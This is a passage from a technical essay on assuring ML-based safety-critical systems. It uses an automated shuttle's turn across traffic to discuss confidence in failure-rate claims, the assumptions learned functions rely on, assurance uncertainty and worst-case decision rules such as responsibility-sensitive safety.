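The rate p is a property of the system and the traffic it meets, while confidence depends on what people know. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) treats the failure rate as a measure of aleatory uncertainty and confidence as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. If an independent team checks the shuttle's test recordings and finds no mistakes, confidence rises even though the shuttle drives as before. Retraining the network could lower the rate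 of unsafe turns but also lower confidence, because the old test results would no longer apply.

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor shows the difference between a reliability claim and confidence in that claim. In the early 1990s, its software-based protection system was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence justified enough confidence in this figure. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup could be relied on more. The regulators accepted the weaker claim, although the software was no less reliable than before. As Bishop and colleagues point out, however, nobody could say how confident the regulators were in either figure, or how confident they needed to be.

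Most standards also leave the required level of confidence unspecified. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, found that IEC 61508 did not specify how confident engineers must be that a system meets its safety integrity level, although it called for more than 70% confidence in hardware failure data. A British study group on computers in nuclear plants had suggested that developers should be as confident as reasonably practicable, to match the existing rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. By 2011, no regulator had formally adopted the suggestion.

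### Confidence as a probability

There are three main accounts of what justifies confidence: the probability of the claim given the evidence, the claim's survival of every credible objection, and compliance with an agreed process.

On the probability account, confidence in a claim C is P(C | E), the probability that an assessor gives C after considering the evidence E. This probability is subjective because it measures the assessor's belief, but it must still obey the rules of probability. A high value does not show that the evidence justifies the belief. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) observe that the assessor may have been almost as confident before seeing the evidence. They also ask how much the evidence changed the belief, and how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false.

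Suppose the shuttle makes 1,000 test turns and none is unsafe. If its true rate of unsafe turns is one in a million, the chance of this result is 99.9%. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times too high, the chance is still about 90%. The result therefore barely distinguishes an adequate shuttle from a bad one.

The main objection to quantifying confidence is that the numbers may be worthless. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway of NASA report little evidence that working engineers would get trustworthy results from any technique for calculating confidence. When they altered the inventors' own examples for 12 such techniques, every technique gave implausible results. The problem remains open. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) notes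 that the usual notations for assurance arguments still generally lack a defined way to obtain confidence.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reply that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. They concede that numbers can also do harm, as when managers relied on risk estimates before the Challenger disaster despite their engineers' concerns about the seals. Their method checks that an argument is logically sound before calculating how strongly it supports its conclusion, and they show that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect it.

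This is only a partial answer, because resisting known counterexamples does not guarantee trustworthy results in practice. But the objection is to calculating confidence from the parts of an argument, not to treating confidence as a probability. Assessors who report 99% confidence still have to explain where the figure came from.

### Confidence that survives objections

A probability can be high because nobody has thought of the reason it should be low. The philosopher Bertrand Russell described someone who looks at a clock showing two o'clock and concludes that it is two. It is two, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is true, and looking at a clock is normally a good reason for it, but it hardly counts as knowledge.

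*The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) uses this problem to define adequate justification. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or unsupported, such as the possibility that the clock has stopped. A belief is indefeasible when it survives every credible defeater and no one can realistically imagine new information that would overturn it.

In the shuttle example, suppose the testers measure every gap with the shuttle's own distance sensor, which overestimates distances in rain. The learned function could agree with the measurements on a million turns and still be unsafe. More testing of the same kind would only make the developers more confident in a false claim. Rushby distinguishes this kind of flaw, which undermines the basis of the evidence, from too little testing. Developers can manage a shortage of tests by running more of them, but they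 have to find the faulty sensor and deal with it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), who set out a method for building assurance cases in *Assurance 2.0*, count confidence as indefeasible even if some doubts remain, as long as people have identified, examined and consciously accepted them. Confidence stops being indefeasible when there may be doubts that nobody knows about.

An obvious objection to that condition is that nobody can know they have thought of everything. Rushby answers that developers can give evidence for completeness. To support a claim that they have found all the hazards, they can explain which method of analysis they used, how diligently they applied it and how well it has worked before. The standard is deliberately demanding because it makes developers commit to definite assumptions that reviewers can challenge.

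This seems a good answer for a conventional aircraft system, whose designers can make conservative choices to keep its behaviour predictable, but it is much weaker for the shuttle. Rushby acknowledges that the approach requires people to be able to know and enumerate the possibilities, and that opaque learned software and busy traffic make this difficult. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider the near-complete understanding it requires infeasible for machine learning. The shuttle's developers might achieve indefeasible confidence in its brakes, but probably not in the network that assesses gaps in traffic.

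Indefeasibility also has no degrees, so it cannot by itself explain why a stricter level should need more confidence. For less critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby still insist on a sound argument but may accept weaker evidence to reduce costs. They then use probability to judge how much this lowers confidence.

### Confidence from an agreed process

Many people stop asking for reasons once a developer has complied with a recognised standard. *Building Confidence* (Haugen, 2025), whose author works for the assurance company DNV, explains why this is tempting. Every justification needs a further justification, and the chain has to end somewhere. An international standard should reflect good industry practice, so compliance looks like a reasonable place to end it.

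For AI, the standard may have no established practice to reflect. Haugen therefore thinks that assessors may have to look beyond compliance and ask why the required methods should work. Bloomfield and colleagues were sceptical of relying on compliance even for conventional systems, and suggested reducing a claim by at least two SILs if it rests mainly on following a process. Under that rule, if the shuttle's developers relied only on compliance, they would have to follow the methods for SIL 3 to claim its SIL 1 target.

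The best defence of the process account is its record in aviation. As of 2020, according to Rushby, no civil aircraft had suffered a catastrophic failure attributed to software developed to level A. He does not count the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because the flight-control software apparently met its requirements and the requirements were wrong. This exclusion is fair when judging a software standard, but it also shows that compliance can support only the narrow claim that software meets its requirements.

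A good record can justify a high probability that the process has worked again, but learned functions do not have one yet.

### How doubt adds to the failure rate

However the developers justify their confidence, the shuttle's operator needs to know the probability that the next turn will be unsafe. This has to reflect both the failure target and the doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues derived an upper bound that requires only the two numbers in the claim:

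- The claim is true with probability 1 − x. The failure rate is then at most y, which contributes at most (1 − x)y.
- The claim is false with probability x. The failure rate could then be as high as 1, which contributes at most x.

Adding the two contributions gives

P(next turn is unsafe) ≤ x + (1 − x)y.

The bound is exact in the worst case, where the failure rate is y if the claim is true and every turn is unsafe if the claim is false. Lowering the bound requires information beyond x and y.

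For the shuttle, y is one in a million and x is 1%, so the bound is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 1 in 100. This is 10,000 times the failure target, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Claiming one unsafe turn in a billion with the same doubt would leave the bound practically unchanged.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same reasoning to catastrophes. Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If the disaster's probability is one in 1,000 when the argument is flawed, its overall probability is just over one in a million, and the report's figure contributes almost nothing to that total. Flaws may be more common than one in 1,000, since they cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all of them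 received the scrutiny given to papers in leading journals.

Ord and colleagues did not assume that a flawed argument makes disaster certain, and the shuttle's developers may also be able to rule out the worst case. If c is the highest possible failure rate when the claim is false, the bound becomes xc + (1 − x)y. Suppose the developers are certain that no more than one turn in 1,000 would be unsafe even if the claim is false. With 1% doubt about the claim, the bound falls to about 1.1 in 100,000.

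The table gives the bound for the shuttle, in unsafe turns per million, with y fixed at one in a million.

| Doubt | No limit if the claim is false | At most 1 in 1,000 | At most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,001 | 101 | 10.9 |
| 1% | 10,001 | 11 | 2.0 |
| 0.1% | 1,001 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.01% | 101 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Reducing the worst-case failure rate by some factor helps about as much as reducing the doubt by the same factor. Which is easier depends on the system, but for a learned function it may well be easier to limit the failure rate.

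### What a strict level demands

If the failure target must hold for the overall probability, including doubt, developers have to aim for a stricter rate than the target. Suppose the shuttle's developers claim one unsafe turn in ten million and want to guarantee an overall probability of one in a million. If they can't limit how high the rate could be when the claim is wrong, their doubt in the claim must be no more than about 0.9 in a million. If they can limit that rate to one in 1,000, their doubt can be as high as about 0.09%, so they need about 99.91% confidence. That is still high, but they might be able to defend it.

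By the same calculation, for a function that is rarely needed and without a limit on the worst case, the doubt alone must stay below the highest failure probability that the SIL allows. SIL 2 therefore needs more than 99% confidence and SIL 4 more than 99.99%. Bloomfield and colleagues think it unlikely that real experts would ever express 99.999% confidence, or that others would believe them if they did.

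A limit on the worst case needs its own justification. Suppose that, if the shuttle's main claim is false, there is a 1% chance that the limit of one in 1,000 is also wrong, in which case nothing is known about the failure rate. This small doubt raises the bound tenfold, from about 1.1 in 100,000 to about 1.1 in 10,000. The doubt could easily be larger if both claims rely on the same evidence. For example, a guard, a separate component that can block a turn, provides little protection against a faulty distance sensor if it uses the same sensor.

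### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

The bound is clearly too pessimistic in one respect, because it allows for a shuttle that makes every turn unsafely, which early trials would reveal. Bishop and colleagues concluded that the bound is too conservative to be useful when it rests only on prior beliefs. In one of their examples, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 2,000. The bound is then about 1 in 95, but it falls to about 1 in 1,750 after only 50 demands without a failure.

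Ord and colleagues accept that the true failure rate may be lower than claimed as well as higher, but they argue that the chance of a lower rate does not help when the claimed probability is extremely small, because almost any alternative is higher. This seems right, and it means that the bound at least errs in the right direction.

A less extreme model gives a better idea of how much doubt raises the failure probability. Bloomfield and colleagues considered an expert who thinks the most likely failure probability is 0.003, which is within SIL 2, but allows for much higher values. If the expert is only 67% confident that the system meets SIL 2, the average failure probability is about 0.01, on the boundary with SIL 1. The worst-case bound for the same confidence is about 1 in 3. The model supports the habit, which Bloomfield and colleagues attribute to safety assessors, of treating a system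 as SIL 1 when the evidence points to SIL 2 but leaves considerable uncertainty.

The 1% doubt is about whether the claim is true at all, and it does not change from turn to turn. If the claim is true, 1,000 turns will very probably all be safe, so the probability of no unsafe turns is at least 98.9%, even in the worst case. The bound is easy to confuse with an ordinary failure rate. If each of the shuttle's turns independently had a 1 in 100 chance of being unsafe, it would almost certainly make an unsafe turn within 1,000 turns. Bishop and colleagues warn against using the bound for a single demand to calculate the chance of surviving many.

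The operator can use the bound to check whether a claim is strong enough to rely on in a wider safety argument, but it is a poor basis for rejecting the shuttle outright, since Haugen rightly counts rejecting a true claim as a risk too. If the claim is false, every shuttle with the same learned function shares the problem, and a hundred shuttles would expose far more people to it than one, so it would make sense to start with a few. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly suggest giving a system a provisional SIL that reflects the initial uncertainty and raising it after a period of operation, provided that the risk analysis accounts for the greater risk in the meantime.

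## The assumptions a learned decision function rests on

Suppose the shuttle's learned function goes through a million recorded turns without accepting a gap that is too short. To conclude anything from this about how it will perform in next week's traffic, the developers must assume, among other things, that the traffic will resemble the recordings and that the cameras will work as they did before.

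Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, define an assumption as a necessary condition for a guarantee to hold. Analysts first establish an abstract guarantee for a model and the data behind it. If the assumptions are true, the guarantee also applies to the real system in its real surroundings. If one is false, nobody should rely on the analysis on the road, even if it contains no errors. A useful assumption must also be falsifiable, so Li and colleagues discarded statements that no observation could disprove, such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably".

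A survey of 104 research papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery found 423 assumptions. Over half of the labels assigned to these assumptions concerned the analysts' models, while only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. The papers rarely stated assumptions about neural networks, even when the system contained one. The shuttle's developers would therefore have to write much of their own list, which should include at least the six assumptions below.

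### The data represent the operating conditions

The traffic the shuttle meets in service should resemble the traffic in its training and test data, both in what happens and in how often. This can stop being true gradually, as electric scooters become common, or overnight, when the operator opens a new route. Developers can easily miss the problem because they usually collect test data alongside training data, so both have the same gaps.

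Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark for systems that learn to plan a path from sensor data, lay within 4 metres of a training scene. They re-split the recordings by area, so that training and test places hardly overlapped, and trained four systems on each split. They compared the results on 7,941 scenes that neither split had used for training. The three systems with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when they had not trained on the area, while the fourth, which had no sensors and could not recognise a place, scored only 1.5 points lower. For DiffusionDrive, whose score fell the most, the share of scenes with a score of zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%.

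The systems had apparently memorised places. Some predicted roads that no camera could see, and DiffusionDrive lost only 0.7 points at places the original training drives had not passed, compared with 6.9 at places they had. An earlier experiment with another system found no loss after removing Pittsburgh from the training data, but it used partly re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh and tested two systems on the original recordings, both lost about 11 points there and less than one elsewhere. They did not test whether the same effect appears in re-rendered scenes.

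A shuttle that serves a single route benefits from having memorised where the lanes run, at least until roadworks move them. The scores become misleading when developers use them to support a claim about new places.

A move between cities can have a much larger effect. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a planner trained only on Boston data had a collision rate of 0.01% in Boston and 0.10%, 0.45% and 0.51% in three districts of Singapore, where people drive on the left. Adapting the planner during operation lowered the Singapore rates, but only to between 0.06% and 0.47%. Before adaptation, the Singapore rates ranged from ten to about fifty times the Boston rate, so no single correction for a new city would have fit all three districts.

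Developers can check this assumption by keeping whole junctions, seasons or vehicle types out of the training data and testing on them. *Fail2Drive* (2026) offers a more controlled check in simulation, pairing each route that has an unfamiliar feature with an equivalent route at the same location that lacks the feature. Testers can then attribute any difference in driving to that feature. Both methods cover only the changes that somebody thought to include.

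### The labels or rewards express what people wanted

If the shuttle's developers label a recorded gap "adequate" whenever a human driver took it, the function will learn which gaps people take, including those where they avoided a collision only because the oncoming driver braked. It could match every label and still begin turns with less than 5 seconds available. A reward for completed turns has the same flaw, because it also counts those turns as successes.

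People seldom state exactly what they want. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* gives the example of "maintain a safe distance", which has no precise meaning until somebody specifies the context, the uncertainty and the assumptions about the environment.

Ordinary testing is poor at finding such errors because it often judges the function against the same labels. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) describes a similar risk in software written by AI agents, where the code, specification and tests may all share one mistaken interpretation. The shuttle's developers need a second way to judge the answers. They could use a roadside camera to measure when each oncoming vehicle reached the crossing point and whether it had to brake, then compare these measurements with the labels.

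Test results can depend greatly on the standard used to judge them. In an example with invented probabilities, Bloomfield and Rushby calculated that an incorrect system would pass its tests 33% of the time, partly because that standard was unreliable. The figure fell to 13% when they required high confidence, before testing began, that the specification was testable.

### The sensors perform as they did in training

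A working sensor can still produce misleading data. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) mentions lens flare, which distorts a video image, and manhole covers, which cause spurious radar reflections. A self-test would probably detect no fault in either case.

Small changes to a working sensor can be just as dangerous. Suppose the shuttle's camera is 2 metres above the road, and the perception system estimates a car's distance from how far below the horizon its wheels appear. A mechanic refits the camera tilted half a degree downward, and nobody updates the software. The system now places a car that is 60 metres away at 81 metres. At 50 km/h, the car is 4.3 seconds away, but the system calculates 5.9 seconds, so the decision function accepts the gap for a turn that takes 5 seconds.

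Technicians could catch this by pointing the camera at a target at a known distance before each day's service, and the software could compare the camera's distances with the radar's. Stating the assumption precisely also helps. Li and colleagues describe a safety proof that holds only if no more than a fixed number of measurements are missing from any run of a given length. If the shuttle's developers allowed at most two missing frames in any ten consecutive frames, the software could count the missing ones.

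### Other road users behave as the developers modelled them

The shuttle's traffic model has to capture how much drivers vary, but it does not need to predict what each driver will do. The 2022 Cruise crash followed a prediction that an approaching car would turn right, but the car went straight. Rueß and Burton add that automated vehicles from other manufacturers may follow different norms, which can make the interaction hard to predict even if each vehicle behaves sensibly by its own norms.

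People may also change their behaviour because of the shuttle. If regular drivers learn that it nearly always waits, some may stop slowing down as they approach the junction. Recordings from before the service began would not include this change.

The operator can compare each predicted arrival time with the actual one, separately for cars, motorcycles and buses, and continue doing so in service. The comparison is clearest when the shuttle declines to turn, because the oncoming driver has less reason to react. When the shuttle does turn, a late arrival may only mean that the driver braked. Developers can instead design for a worst case, such as a maximum acceleration for oncoming cars, but the safety limit then depends on the assumption that nobody exceeds that maximum.

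### The deployed model matches the tested one

In *Logic and Epistemology*, Rushby asks whether a program as analysts reason about it corresponds to the behaviour of the actual system, including its compiler, operating system, libraries and hardware. *Understanding* (2026) points out that even when software has been proved correct, people still need to know whether the models behind the proof are valid and how far to trust the tools.

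This is probably the easiest of the six assumptions to check. A digital fingerprint can confirm that the file on the shuttle is the one the developers tested. A different processor could still produce slightly different results from the same file, so engineers should also run a fixed set of inputs on the vehicle and compare the outputs with the original ones.

Updates to other parts of the system can cause problems even when the decision function is unchanged. If engineers install a new version of the perception software that reports distances slightly differently, the decision function will receive inputs unlike those in its tests, so they have to test the two together again.

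### Nobody is manipulating the inputs or the data

An attacker could deliberately break one of the other assumptions by interfering with what the sensors receive, corrupting the training data or replacing the model. A low failure rate is little protection against this, because the target of one unsafe turn in a million applies to ordinary traffic, and an attacker who finds a rare situation in which the function fails may be able to create it repeatedly.

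Developers can restrict who may change the data and the model, record where the data came from, and compare sensors that work in different ways. Security specialists can look for weaknesses. A long period without an attack is weak evidence that a system is secure, since perhaps nobody has tried to attack it.

### What different techniques assume

Rueß and Burton separate safety problems caused by the difficulty of the task from those caused by the technique. A vehicle turning across traffic has to deal with unpredictable drivers, imperfect sensors and possible attackers, whatever technique it uses to decide. The choice of technique mainly affects where the intended behaviour comes from and how easily people can inspect it.

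Supervised learning, in which the function learns from labelled examples, needs correct labels and examples that cover the conditions of use. For driving, it also assumes that the function's small errors will not lead the vehicle into situations the examples don't cover. A shuttle that creeps too far into the junction will sense the traffic from an angle that seldom appears in recordings of careful drivers.

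Reinforcement learning replaces the labels with a reward. Developers don't need to know the right answer for every gap, but they need a reward that ranks the outcomes properly. If the function learns in a simulator, the simulated drivers must also react like real ones. This assumption is demanding because training favors any tactic that earns a high reward, including tactics that work only on simulated drivers.

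Rule-based planning needs no training data for the decision itself. Putzer and Wozniak (2020) emphasise in *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* that a system can behave autonomously without using AI. Reviewers can read and challenge a rule about the smallest acceptable gap. But the rule usually depends on learned perception, so with the tilted camera it would make the same mistake as a learned function. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) describes the classical chain from perception through prediction to planning as reliable but prone to compounding errors. The people who write the rule must also foresee the situations that matter, which is difficult in an open environment.

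A language-model planner chooses actions using a model that learned mostly from text. Its validity depends on written knowledge carrying over to driving, the scene description including whatever matters, and the model interpreting its instructions as intended. The shuttle's developers may not know what the model was trained on, in which case they cannot check whether the data represent their junction. If a supplier hosts the model, they may not control when it changes either. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* reports that language models without driving-specific training performed poorly at driving, while models with such training were robust across several tasks. General models have improved quickly since those tests, so their poor results may be out of date, but the developers could not learn what data a model was trained on from seeing it drive better.

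For the shuttle's turn, an explicit rule with learned perception seems the easiest option to assure, because the important requirement can be stated in one sentence. It would be less attractive at a crowded junction where drivers wave each other through, because the rule would need many exceptions, each with its own assumptions.

### Assurance uncertainty and the semantic gap

Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, use "assurance uncertainty" to mean a lack of knowledge about whether a system's safety argument is complete and valid. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, look for the causes of this uncertainty in order to close the gaps that keep autonomous AI systems from reaching a level of integrity comparable with that of conventional safety-critical systems.

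They distinguish specification insufficiencies from performance insufficiencies. If the shuttle accepts a gap of 4.8 seconds for its 5-second turn, its performance is insufficient. The specification is insufficient if, for example, the requirements cover only oncoming traffic and omit an ambulance approaching from behind. The shuttle could then meet every requirement and still block the ambulance. More training might correct the misjudged gap but would not supply the missing requirement, and tests based on the requirements would not reveal the omission.

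The omission is an example of the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have managed to specify. Burton and McDermid give three causes. The environment is complex and unpredictable, the system and its interactions with people and other machines are too, and people hand over decisions to a system that lacks their understanding of the context.

A complex environment also weakens the evidence. Suppose ten conditions affect the shuttle's turn, such as rain, low sun or a parked van, and each is either present or absent. That gives 1,024 combinations. A million test turns would average almost 1,000 per combination, but real traffic does not cover the combinations evenly, and some dangerous ones might not occur at all. Ten yes-or-no conditions are still a very crude description of a junction. Burton and Herd therefore relate uncertainty in safety arguments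 to the complexity of both the task and the learned model.

One proposed remedy is to write down how the conditions cause one another. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) describes models that combine fixed constraints, probabilities and causal links to define when a system can operate safely. Engineers could use them to trace hazards, derive requirements and decide what to monitor during operation.

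For the shuttle, such a model might link low sun to glare in the camera, glare to late detection of motorcycles, and late detection to turns with too little room. It might also link low sun to oncoming drivers who notice the shuttle late and so brake late. Low sun would then undermine the assumptions about both sensors and other drivers, and separate reviews of the camera and the traffic data could easily miss this shared cause. The developers might respond by requiring a longer gap when the sun is low, or by excluding those periods from the operational design domain.

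However, the causal model is itself an assumption, and it cannot contain a link that nobody thought of. The University of York similarly asks how anyone can know that a world model inside an AI system is adequate for safety assurance. Zou and colleagues illustrate their method with driving examples, but examples alone cannot show that engineers who use it miss fewer hazards.

Reflective assurance presumably means that people also examine the assurance argument itself, including any doubts about it and whether its assumptions still hold. Burton and McDermid give a good reason to do this repeatedly, since the system, its environment and society's view of tolerable risk can all change after approval. If the city opened the shuttle's oncoming bus lane to motorcycles, the operator would have to reconsider the argument even if the shuttle had had no incidents. Burton and colleagues expect their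 proposals to reduce the gaps somewhat if developers combine them.

### Discounting confidence for doubtful assumptions

Doubt about the assumptions should lower confidence in the claim, and elementary probability shows by how much. Let C be the claim that no more than one of the shuttle's turns in a million is unsafe, and let A mean that every listed assumption holds. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, build on the law of total probability:

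P(C) = P(C | A) × P(A) + P(C | not A) × P(not A).

The first product is the probability that the assumptions hold and the claim is true. The second is the probability that the claim is true even though at least one assumption has failed. Developers who know nothing about how the shuttle copes with a failed assumption can drop the second product. Since it cannot be negative, this leaves a lower bound:

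P(C) ≥ P(C | A) × P(A).

They can find a lower bound for P(A) from their doubt in each assumption. The probability that at least one assumption fails is no greater than the sum of the individual doubts, so

P(A) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

Suppose the shuttle's developers list every assumption above except the one about manipulation, and have 1% doubt in each of the five. The probability that all five hold is at least 95%. If the developers are 99% confident in the claim when the assumptions hold, their overall confidence in it is at least 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%.

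This bound is valid however the doubts are related, because it assumes the worst case, in which no two assumptions ever fail together. If the five failed independently, the bound would rise only from 94.05% to 94.15%, and if they always failed together, it would be 98%. Overlapping failures therefore raise the bound, provided that the 1% figures are correct. Those figures are less believable if they all come from one set of recordings, because an error in the recordings could make every estimate too low.

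Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend adding doubts or multiplying confidences for general use. Both methods give very low confidence in large arguments and take little account of how the argument works. With 100 assumptions at 1% doubt each, the doubts add up to 100%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. Adding doubts is more reasonable for the shuttle's short list, where the argument needs every item.

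Even so, 94% is far below the 99.91% confidence that the failure target required in the earlier calculation, even though that calculation limited unsafe turns to one in 1,000 if the claim was false. Dividing the remaining 0.09% of doubt equally among the five assumptions and the claim that depends on them leaves 0.015% for each. It is hard to imagine anyone defending 99.985% confidence that other drivers will behave as the data suggest.

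Developers can recover some confidence from the product they dropped if the system can meet its requirements even when the assumptions fail, an ability Herd and colleagues call resilience. If the shuttle had a 50% chance of still meeting its target after an assumption failed, overall confidence would be at least 96.5%. Runtime checks that detect a failed assumption and stop the shuttle from turning could provide this resilience.

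Herd and colleagues' example is a network that recognises roadworks signs so that a car can return control to its driver. It recognised 500 of 510 signs. They judged it about 91% likely that the camera would be working normally, and assumed no knowledge of what would happen otherwise. The simple lower bound is about 89%. Their method, which distinguishes disbelief from lack of evidence, gives an average of 98% and a cautious lower limit of about 90%. The average is practically the same as for a camera known to be working, which seems too generous when nothing is known about the alternative, so the lower limit is a better basis for a safety decision.

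### Assumptions that nobody listed

The shuttle's developers left manipulation off their list of assumptions and calculated a bound of 94%. If they had included it with 10% doubt, the bound would have been about 84%. Their 99% conditional confidence should already have allowed for manipulation, because it is supposed to cover every way the claim could be false while the listed assumptions hold. But people are likely to base that figure on test results, which do not reflect a danger that nobody considered.

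Burton and McDermid use the term "ontological uncertainty" for complete ignorance of a relevant aspect of the system, and they conclude that resolving it requires measures external to the system. For the shuttle, these could include incident reports from other operators and reviewers who did not help write the list. Such measures are still needed when formal methods are used, because even accepted formal specifications may omit assumptions, as *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* warns.

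Bloomfield and Rushby allow an argument to include an explicit concern about a missing or unknown part, with its own estimate of confidence. The shuttle's developers could add "something we have not thought of" to their original five assumptions and give it 5% doubt, which would reduce the bound to about 89%. They could not derive the 5% from traffic data, but could estimate it from how often outside reviewers had found missing assumptions in their earlier projects. If reviewers had found one in most of those projects, 5% would be too low.

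## Safety limits when the system sees only part of the situation

The shuttle's failure target covers many turns, so the shuttle also needs a way to tell whether a particular turn is safe enough, using only what its sensors can detect.

### From a belief to a permitted turn

One approach is to calculate how likely the turn is to be unsafe, and to go only if that probability is low enough. The calculation starts from a belief, which here means a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. For the shuttle, a state might consist of the oncoming car's distance and speed. When a sensor supplies an observation o, Bayes's rule updates the probability of each state s:

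P(s | o) = P(o | s) × P(s) / P(o).

States that made the observation likely become more probable. The software then adds up the probabilities of all the states in which the turn would be unsafe, and permits the turn only if

P(unsafe | observations) ≤ t,

where t is the risk threshold. If the probabilities are correct and t is one in a million, then on average no more than one permitted turn in a million will be unsafe, and the shuttle meets its failure target. A looser threshold might also meet the target if most turns were much safer than t, but some individual turns would then be riskier than the target.

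Suppose an oncoming car has just come into view. The shuttle's sensor measures its distance as 85 m, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5 m, but the shuttle has not yet measured its speed. In the 5 seconds the turn takes, a car at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) covers 70 m, and a car at 20 m/s covers 100 m.

If nobody speeds, the turn is unsafe only if the true distance is below 70 m, which is three standard deviations less than the reading. The probability of that is about 0.1%. If 2% of drivers travel at 20 m/s, the risk is

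0.98 × 0.00135 + 0.02 × 0.99865 ≈ 0.021,

or about 2%. Almost all of it comes from the speeding drivers, for whom 85 m is very probably too short.

The shuttle could also make a quick speed check. Suppose the check flags 95% of speeding cars and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If it does not flag this car, the probability that the car is speeding falls from 2% to about 0.1%.

| What the shuttle assumes or observes | Risk at a measured gap of 85 m | Measured gap needed for one in a million |
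|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds | 0.1% | 94 m |
| 2% of drivers speed | 2% | 120 m |
| 2% speed, but the check does not flag this car | 0.2% | 116 m |

The check removes nearly 90% of the risk at 85 m but shortens the required gap by only 4 m. The target is so strict that even a 0.1% chance of a speeding car is too large to ignore.

The required gaps also depend on rare sensor errors. The 94 m figure is correct only if the normal distribution is still accurate almost five standard deviations from the reading, and the developers would need millions of measurements to check that. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out that any series of readings might be wildly inaccurate, and that a vehicle may not have time to take enough readings to make this unlikely enough. If one reading in 10,000 belonged to the wrong car, and half of the resulting turns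 were unsafe, the shuttle would miss its target by a factor of 50, no matter how long a gap it required.

### Expected cost and the worst case

Classical decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility, or equivalently the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that the turn is unsafe, L the cost of an unsafe turn and w the cost of waiting. If a safe turn costs nothing, the shuttle should go when pL < w, which means when

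p < w / L.

This is also a risk threshold, but it changes with the cost of waiting. If an unsafe turn counts as 100 times as bad as a wait, the threshold is 1%. At 85 m the shuttle would then go if nobody speeds and wait if 2% of drivers speed. If running late tripled the cost of waiting, the shuttle would go in both cases. To reproduce the failure target, the developers would have to count an unsafe turn as a million times as bad as a wait and keep that ratio fixed however late the shuttle was. It seems better to set the safety limit separately and use expected cost only to choose among the actions that satisfy it.

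Fox and Krause (1991), in *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems*, object to using numbers to weigh options, because it is hard to assign an objective utility to death or pain, and people value outcomes in several ways that do not reduce easily to one scale. They propose that software instead collect arguments for and against each option and label them with terms such as "supported", "opposed" or "eliminated". In a comparison on about 400 patients with stomach and bowel conditions, rules without numerical probabilities diagnosed about as accurately as a Bayesian program and used only half as much information about symptoms.

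Another cited study found that a purely symbolic system behaved differently from a probabilistic one only when the diagnosis was uncommon, with a prior probability of 3% or less. This is less encouraging for the shuttle, because the speeding drivers who cause nearly all of the risk at 85 m are 2% of traffic. A label such as "opposed" would not distinguish them from a group a hundred times rarer.

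A third approach uses no probabilities and requires the turn to be safe whatever other people do. Developers must still assume a limit on how fast drivers can go, since without one no gap is long enough, but they don't need to estimate how many drivers speed. If they assume that nobody exceeds 20 m/s and that no reading is more than 20 m too long, the shuttle needs a measured gap of 120 m. This is the same gap as for 2% of drivers speeding, but the worst-case gap would still be 120 m if only one driver in a billion sped.

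A strict worst-case rule also makes driving impossible. Koopman and colleagues observe that if cars treated every parked vehicle as hiding a child about to run out, traffic would be permanently gridlocked. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. In their model, the car therefore plans for the worst behaviour that a driver can reasonably expect.

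### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It formalises five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule gives a safe following distance. In the worst case it allows for, the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the model assumes possible. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time and only then starts to brake. The minimum safe distance is

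d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

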